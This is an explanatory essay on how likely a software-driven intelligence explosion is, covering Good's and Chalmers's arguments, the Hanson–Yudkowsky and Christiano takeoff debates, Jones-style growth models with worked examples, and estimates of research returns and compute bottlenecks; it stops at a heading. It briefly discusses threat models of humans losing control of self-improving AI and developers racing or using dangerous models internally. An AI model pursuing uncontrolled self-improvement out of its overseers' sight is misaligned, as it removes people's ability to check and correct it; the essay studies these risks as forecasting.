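# How likely a rapid intelligence explosion is, and whether AI developers will hold back

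## The two claims and how they depend on each other

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of artificial intelligence (AI) progress in which AI systems take over the work of AI research and each generation helps build the next one faster. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued about the idea since the 1960s, and for most of that time it was speculation. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, now aim to automate their own research. AI systems already write most of the code at these companies, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include university researchers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

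Much of the worry about a rapid intelligence explosion rests on two claims. The first is that AI able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The second is that developers under competitive pressure will not restrain themselves when this becomes dangerous. Chan and colleagues worry that new means of biological or cyber attack could arrive before the defences do, that people could lose control of the systems, and that whoever holds the best system could escape the checks that rivals and institutions normally provide. A person can hold either claim without the other, since they may expect companies to race even if progress is slow, or expect an explosion but trust developers to stop in time.

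### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The statistician I. J. Good made the original case in a few lines. As premises and conclusion, the argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
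3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make. Good added that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later writers often drop but an account in Gizmodo keeps. Still, Good opens the paper's abstract by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

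The fourth line does not follow from the first three. For the sequence to keep going, each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and judged it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If it holds and every generation improves on the last by 10%, 49 generations bring a hundredfold gain. If returns instead halve with each generation, in Chalmers's example from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, and there is no explosion.

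Chalmers found the thesis plausible because small differences in design ability among humans already seem to make large differences in what people design. His example compares Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, with an average person. This intuition depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded that for any scale of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

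The argument also works without a general notion of intelligence. Chalmers showed that it needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps in making systems with more of that same ability, plus some link between that ability and others that people care about, such as science. Most current versions of the argument use skill at AI research as that ability. How much other abilities would grow along with it remains a separate question.

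### What counts as an explosion

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances which would otherwise take years into months or less. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones in turn. This second term is much the wider of the two. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies it even where humans still do almost all of the work, and where the gains quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the industry at the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI", a remark that appears in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

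AI progress can come from hardware or software. "Compute" usually means the computing hardware, and its use, needed to train, run and experiment on AI. Adding compute is slow because new chip plants and data centres take years to build, but better algorithms, data and code can be used in further AI research right away. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from these improvements alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Most of the recent argument is about this kind, because a developer could start one without waiting for new chips.

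Writers have used "rapid" to mean very different things. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, which easily fits the definition above. Older discussions used the term "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. According to AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. By that standard, an explosion that packs a decade of progress into a year would be only moderate.

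### The early dispute over speed

The economist Robin Hanson expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy at once. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article of June 2008, Hanson placed it in a series with farming and industry, each of which had brought a sudden jump in the rate of growth. A third jump of similar size would speed growth up between 60- and 250-fold. In the passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, Hanson concluded that world output would come to double every week to month, instead of every 15 years or so. (The stated multiples actually give something slower, between three weeks and three months.)

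Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected a local event he called "foom", in which one project builds an AI that crosses a threshold, becomes able to improve itself, and leaves everyone else behind, much as humans left chimpanzees behind. He later insisted, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that this thesis differed from that of a general economic speed-up. A later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the typical scenario as a "brain in a box in a basement", with a small team, very little compute and a window of days, weeks or perhaps months.

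Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on a shared blog. In *What Core Argument?*, Hanson (2008) understood Yudkowsky to propose that a single AI could go from unimportant to world-conquering in roughly a week, doubling about sixty times. Hanson objected that dozens of factors usually promote one another's growth, with diminishing returns, and that the combined result is nearly always steady exponential growth. In a live debate in 2011, Hanson added that a project in a basement misses all the small improvements that firms in an open economy get from one another.

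Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has many visible flaws, so an AI could pass the human level just by correcting them. Hanson thought this proved little, because seeing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone to build a car. They disagreed less about timing than it seemed. Yudkowsky did not insist on a single week, and wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

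A decade later, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, shifted the question to what happens before the most powerful systems exist. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across the world, and thought the second was more likely. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) summarizes the reasoning: a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact, so weaker systems should transform the world first.

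Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern, and the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for the other side. If an AI slightly short of the human level were as useless to the economy as a chimpanzee, its successor would come as a shock. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make every version of their systems useful.

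Christiano's term for this, "slow takeoff", is misleading. It means that the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly four times the rate implied by Hanson's 15-year doubling. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares one such path, forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson forecasts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

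### How a developer builds a frontier model

Whether any of this could happen through software depends on what AI research consists of. The work falls roughly into six steps, which overlap in practice:

1. Data: staff collect text, code and other material, generate synthetic data, and build practice tasks that come with a way of checking the answers.
2. Experiments: researchers think up changes to the algorithms or the data, try them on small models, and extrapolate to full size.
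3. Code: engineers write and debug the software that spreads the training over a great many chips.
4. The training run: the chips adjust the model's internal numbers, again and again, so that it predicts the data better. A run can take three months or more.
5. Post-training: the model attempts tasks, software or people score the attempts, and further training reinforces what worked.
6. Testing and use: staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves, put it to work inside the company, and may later release it.

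AI research happens almost entirely on a computer, and much of it has a clear measure of success, so Chan and colleagues think it may be automated before most other work. An AI system can write the code, generate the data, run the experiments and score the attempts. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that people still chose the goals, designed the experiments and decided which results counted as progress, but these tasks are also intellectual work of the kind Good had in mind.

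Extra labour, however clever, leaves two limits in place. Experiments need chips, and a long training run takes months no matter who supervises it. Developers can partly get around the second limit by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time from one model to the successor it helped build the "generation time", which matters a good deal in the mathematics of growth.

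### What a developer can hold back

Restraint here means any choice by a developer to delay, limit or forgo building or using a more capable model because of its danger. A delay for want of chips or customers does not count. There are four things a developer can restrain:

- Training. The company does not start a run, or stops one. A temporary stop to some or all training of more capable models is a pause.
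- Internal use. The model exists, but the company keeps it away from certain work. Under a waiting period, staff may not use a new model to improve later ones until a set time after its training has passed.
- Release. The company keeps the model from customers, while perhaps using it in house.
- The pace of all three. Pacing slows the rate of capability gains without stopping them, for instance through a limit on the gain in any one month.

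The feedback loop depends on internal use. A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public but uses it to develop its successor protects its customers without slowing an explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use the relevant systems internally first, and that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing.

The second claim is that competition overcomes all these forms of restraint, because each developer expects a rival to gain whatever advantage it gives up. Chalmers anticipated this in 2010, writing that financial, intellectual or military competition may push the builders of AI to ignore constraints. He had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to prevent human-level AI because of the risk of an explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make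 a foreign power more likely to get there first.

### Why speed and restraint affect each other

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create more intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of desire or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thought the last two, which are motivational, were the most likely. A forecast of an intelligence explosion therefore depends partly on what developers and governments will choose, and someone who expects developers to hold back has a reason to doubt that an explosion will happen even if it is technically possible.

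A fast explosion in turn gives developers more to lose by holding back. If a rival is three months behind the leader, the gap at today's pace amounts to three months of progress. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold and the rival still trails by three months, the gap amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists this widening gap among the reasons to fear a winner-take-all contest, and Chan and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to strike first. A fast explosion also shortens the time in which companies or governments could agree to hold back together.

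Slower progress gives developers more chances to act. If Christiano is right that weaker systems will transform the world first, accidents, public alarm and legislation can all come before the most dangerous models. Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, infers that people who expect a slower takeoff should work more on steering government and corporate policy. But in a gradual takeoff many developers have similar capabilities, so if one company holds back, the others can still go on. In a sudden local takeoff a single project controls the process, and its decision to stop might be enough.

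The time a slower takeoff gives the world to respond also depends on whether anyone outside the project can see it. When Yudkowsky allowed that a foom might last two years, Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

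## A growth model of AI that improves AI

Chalmers's proportionality thesis depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up or slows down the next one. Economists have an equation for how research effort improves technology, and several researchers have applied it to AI systems that do AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), introduce the idea with a toy example.

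Suppose a company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

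Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up in the second case because the workforce doubles each time, while the work needed for the next doubling grows by only half. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published a general version of this in 1995, to explain the growth of whole economies:

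dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which the technology improves. Applied to AI, the symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of the software. The simplest measure is how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. They duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, so doubling their number usually less than doubles progress. With λ at 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
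- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage gain that a given team can make in a year by about a quarter.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, the amount of labour depends on the software. A company that devotes a fixed amount of compute C to running AI researchers has L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets it run twice as many. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software:

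growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves, while a smaller λ makes the growth rate fall. Researchers usually write the condition for accelerating progress as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. This ratio is also the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can try to estimate it now from human work, before AI takes over the research.

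Here r always means the ratio λ/β. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead uses r for 1+λ−β, the exponent on A after substituting L = C × A into the equation. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but otherwise they differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

### A worked example

The equation also gives the time until progress is m times as fast as at the start:

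time = (1 − 1/m) / (g × (λ − β))

Here g is the starting growth rate. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and the software at first doubles every six months, which is about the rate Eth and Davidson estimate for recent years. Then g is 1.39 a year, and progress becomes ten times as fast after 0.9 / (1.39 × 0.2), or about 3.2 years, when the software has improved 100,000-fold. The next tenfold increase in pace takes only four more months, and shortly after that, at 3.6 years, the formula gives an infinite pace.

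The starting pace matters as much as the exponents. If full automation immediately makes research eight times faster, everything in the example takes an eighth as long, and the 3.2 years shrink to about five months.

Raising β to 0.8 makes r 0.75. The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. After 3.6 years the growth rate has halved, and the software is 32 times better than at the start. After ten years it is about 760 times better, whereas it would be a million times better if it had kept doubling every six months.

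A fizzle of this kind can still be fast for a while if it starts with a large jump. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think the best AI systems improve at roughly this yearly rate today, but that includes gains from new chips and higher spending. In their case, the improvement would happen without new chips, at a time when AI could already do the work of AI researchers. If r were 3 instead, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

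### What Davidson and Houlden put into their simulation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used the equation to make a forecast. Their simulation starts when a developer deploys AI that can do all of the developer's research. They picture 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on.

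They change the simple model in two ways. First, because research also needs experiments, they give labour only half the weight in producing new ideas and give the other half to compute for experiments. In the derivation, λ × 0.5 therefore replaces λ. Second, they add a ceiling, because software cannot improve for ever. Each time the software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the ceiling.

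The first uncertain input is the starting jump, or how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers begin. Davidson and Houlden used a survey of only five human researchers, whose answers imply about a tenfold jump on average. When the same people estimated each source of the gain separately, the total came to 28-fold. Jones's equation gives 15-fold, because having thirty times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and having them think thirty times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. The median is lower than most of their estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easy improvements.

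For r they begin with 1.4, an estimate for image recognition by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They then adjust it five times:

1. Up to 2.8, because more efficient training produces more capable AI researchers as well as more of them.
2. Up to 4, for improvements that developers make after the main training run.
3. Down to 3, because compute for experiments stops growing.
4. Down to 1.7, because researchers can no longer pick up the easy gains that each new scale of hardware used to offer.
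5. Down to 1.2, because returns will have worsened by the time AI does all the research.

Each step is a judgement, and any of the last three could have been large enough to bring the result below 1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

The last big input is the distance to the ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden are least sure of. They suppose that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up and learning. Matching the brain would save about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or between two and six given the uncertainty. They also list ways to do better than the brain, such as better teaching material, more time to learn and direct communication between copies, and guess that these add another four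 to ten. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. Nobody has seen gains that large. The largest they mention is about a hundredfold, over three years, in the efficiency of training a system like GPT-2. They note that the sceptics Erdil and Barnett expect no more than one order of magnitude from a software explosion.

### What comes out

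Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. At least three years of progress happened within one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years did in 18%, which they round to 60% and 20%. A year of progress here means a year of total AI progress at recent rates, including the share that came from more chips. For scale, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

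The table shows how much of this comes from the feedback loop by comparing the simulation with a calculation in which the pace jumps and then stays constant. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. With compute fixed, software must therefore improve six times as fast as it does now to produce three years of total progress in one year, and twenty times as fast to produce ten. Even without feedback, the range for the starting jump gives a 60% chance of at least a sixfold jump and a 17% chance of at least a twentyfold one.

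| Progress | Within one year, simulation | Within one year, jump alone | Within four months, simulation | Within four months, jump alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 17% | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the model runs in which progress speeds up and those in which it slows down seem to roughly cancel out. The well-known figures of 60% and 20% are therefore mostly a forecast of how much a large number of AI researchers would help at first, and the main evidence for that is a handful of opinions. Over the shorter window, acceleration doubles the chance of three years' progress and is the only way to get ten years' progress.

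At the central values, the feedback is very weak. With λ at 0.6, labour's weight at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the exponent on A is only 0.05, so the pace would double only after the software had improved about a million-fold. Well before then, r would have dropped below 1 as the software approached its ceiling. The dramatic runs start with a much higher r. With r at 2.5, the pace doubles after about five doublings of the software.

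Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They suspect the rise came from using more favourable values for r and for the distance to the ceiling, which they did because the simulation starts earlier.

They put little faith in the exact numbers and call the analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation. But they believe that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but will not be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

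In this forecast, Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody slows the work down to understand the new systems, make them safe or check the legal risks. In the earlier paper, Eth and Davidson suggest that the public might demand restrictions whenever progress looked too fast and remove them when it looked too slow, as happened with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. This might keep growth close to a steady exponential. Without such intervention, the equation gives steady exponential growth only if r is exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

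### Estimating r from the record

Whether progress accelerates depends on r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) tried to estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field every year, and the results of that effort by estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given performance had fallen. They then used Bayesian statistics to find which values of λ and β fit both.

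The central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold, while the other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below it.

Ho and Whitfill do not trust their data much. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also had only one average rate of software progress per field, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

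In their second attempt, Ho and Whitfill use data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. They put the continuous annual growth rates at 1.3 for spending on compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, research inputs grew at about 1.15 a year, and r is just below 1. This method leaves out research done outside the company. Academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate. Accounting for how a fixed stock of chips limits research would lower it. In a simple version of that calculation, Ho and Whitfill cut all their estimates to a third, which puts every one below 1.

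Chan and colleagues nevertheless use the paper-based estimates to work out how fast an explosion could be. The averages across the three fields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. They start with software that doubles every 4.5 months, and each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out any starting jump, which would make the explosion faster, but it assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

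Their r, at about 1.4, is lower than the 1.5 in the worked example above, yet progress reaches the tenfold pace in less than half the time and after a software gain of only a few hundredfold. This is partly because of the faster start, but mostly because λ is so high. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them, which is much larger here, determines how sharply. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model rules out values above 1, and Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They attribute the high estimate to limited data, and hope that the ratio is more reliable than either number alone. If λ is really 0.6 and the ratio stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes nearly three years instead of 17 months, and requires an almost million-fold software gain. I therefore trust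 the 1.5-year figure much less than the estimate of r behind it.

The derivation also assumes that better software, measured by A, means more AI researchers but never cleverer ones. Ord points out that this makes it a model of a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion, though perhaps a useful lower bound, since the AI could also work on its own intelligence. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. Accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. It would raise r if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, and lower it if intelligence has grown much more slowly than efficiency.

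### Ideas that get harder to find

Most fields of research need more and more effort to get the same result. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad's example closest to AI is chips. Their capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so the industry needed far more labour and capital to keep up that pace.

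The β in the equation already represents this effect. Progress need not slow as ideas get harder to find, because the workforce may grow faster than the difficulty. Eth and Davidson cite computing hardware as an encouraging example. They estimate that each doubling of cumulative research spending has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times, an r of about 7, although they think this may be somewhat too high. This is compatible with Thorstad's eighteen-fold decline, because the results grew much faster than the effort even though each researcher achieved less. If the chips had been able to do the research, their numbers would have grown more than fast enough to keep up with the rising difficulty.

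Thorstad's other argument is harder to answer. An intelligence explosion needs rapid growth to continue over many orders of magnitude, and past growth does not show that it will. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, even a small decline in research productivity becomes substantial when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. Thorstad gives world population as an example of growth that did not last. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

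The same history can also support the other side. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years population grew faster the larger it was, which is the pattern of an r above 1. So this kind of feedback operated for a very long time and then stopped. Davidson and Houlden try to account for such a stop with their ceiling, but they admit that returns could worsen much sooner than they assume, or hold up until the ceiling is close.

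How much this matters depends on the claim. Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and estimates of r with error ranges on both sides of 1 clearly don't provide it. The claim that AI will make three years of progress in one is much smaller, and it can come true even if r is below 1. A later philosophical paper, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

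### How long one cycle takes

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea immediately improved all the AI researchers. In practice, someone has to build and train the next system before it can help. Ord examines how this delay affects the vertical asymptote, the date at which the formula gives infinity.

Ord's first result is that growth can be faster than any exponential without having an asymptote. In the simple model, faster-than-exponential growth always has an asymptote, but only because the model raises A to a fixed power. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to A × log(A), A eventually overtakes any exponential but is still finite at every date.

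The second result is that an asymptote requires the generation time, the time for one trip round the feedback loop, to shorten towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote. If the cycles take a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and even a fixed gain per cycle adds up to infinity. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they also shorten towards zero, but their total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gain from each cycle.

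Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but pretraining a better model takes months, and the quick loops would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, settle into a fast but steady exponential when that time can get no shorter, and finally level off.

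Eth and Davidson considered training time before Ord's paper appeared, and they expect it to delay an explosion but not prevent one. A developer whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulation. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training time must halve, and the developer gives up one doubling of software efficiency to achieve that. The results changed little, with a 57% chance of fitting three years of progress into one and a 19% chance of fitting in ten. But this version sets no minimum length for training runs, so it does not cover the case that Ord considers most likely.

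Progress could still be very fast if there were a minimum cycle time. If that minimum were a month, and each month-long cycle doubled the efficiency of training, efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. That is more than three and a half years of progress at the recent rate. None of the modellers expects A to reach infinity anyway. Ord gives a simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times faster and the pace never rises again. That would bring a decade of progress every year.

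Ord's results matter more for predicting an explosion. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on its entire future course, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote. Near the threshold, small differences in r or generation time lead to very different outcomes, and the available measurements are rough. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times.

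Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, conclude that the route to an explosion through software alone is coherent and that no evidence so far rules it out. Davidson and Eth are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check on their model. The group thinks diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but it has only indirect evidence about tasks that are hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. It also warns that historical data may overstate r, because software improved while compute was growing rapidly, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. It thinks the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion requires, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

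## A test of whether compute limits the speed-up

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI multiplies research labour while the stock of chips stays the same. The AI researchers still need those chips to run experiments, so the speed-up depends heavily on how much extra labour can achieve without extra compute. Davidson and Houlden assumed an answer by giving labour and compute equal weight in their simulation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the answer from the spending of four AI companies, but got two results that contradict each other.

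### Elasticity of substitution

They wanted to know the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily research labour can stand in for compute when compute is scarce. It comes from a standard formula in economics, the production function with constant elasticity:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

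Suppose the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and AI then raises L to 100. If σ is 2, the bracket is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, and squaring it gives an output of about 30. If σ is 0.5, the bracket is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505, and raising it to the outer exponent of −1 gives about 2. If σ is 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so the 99 new ones have none to use and output stays at 1.

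| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 0.83 | 6 | about 30 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether an explosion is possible depends on which they are. If they are substitutes, fully automated research accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple growth model. If they are complements, extra labour eventually stops helping, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

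### What four companies spent

A company that wants its research done cheaply will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff. σ measures the size of this shift. If the relative price of compute halves and the company then uses twice as much per employee, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2, and if it uses the same amount, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. (Those years actually add up to 25.) The measurements are rough:

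- Labour is the company's total headcount according to PitchBook, a business database, which does not separate researchers from other staff.
- Wages come from published accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu relied on job adverts, salary websites and news reports.
- The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.
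- Research compute is simply a third of the company's estimated training compute, because The Information, a news site, had reported a ratio of 1:3 at OpenAI in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu call the last of these their coarsest variable. An error in this ratio would not affect their results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, both results could be wrong. The ratio's level is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of 9:1, although "experiments" here includes all training that did not feed directly into a public product.

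In the baseline model, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and with equal weights a hundredfold rise in labour would raise output about 35-fold.

The alternative model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu measure this by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is close to zero, labour and experiments are almost perfect complements, and extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

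The contrast remained when Whitfill and Wu excluded 2024, when AI might already have helped with research, and when they used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But the baseline estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, though it is below their own threshold. In practice the difference would take a long time to show, because at 0.89, with equal weights, the ceiling on output is around 300 times the starting level.

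### Why one assumption reverses the answer

Over the period, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Buyers do this when one input can easily replace another, so computation and labor are substitutes in the baseline model's estimate.

Compute can instead be measured by the number of experiments it buys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of computation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. An experiment at a fixed fraction of that size then costs five times as much. If wages have only doubled, experiments have become more expensive relative to staff, yet companies spend a larger share of their money on them. Buyers do this when they cannot manage without something, so the same spending is now evidence that experiments and staff are complements.

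Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left the estimate unchanged. The alternative suffers more from the assumed ratio of 1:3. A fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be "badly wrong", and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in their 2026 paper. I would not change my view much in either direction because of these numbers. The useful result is that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with frontier models.

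### Ways round a shortage of compute

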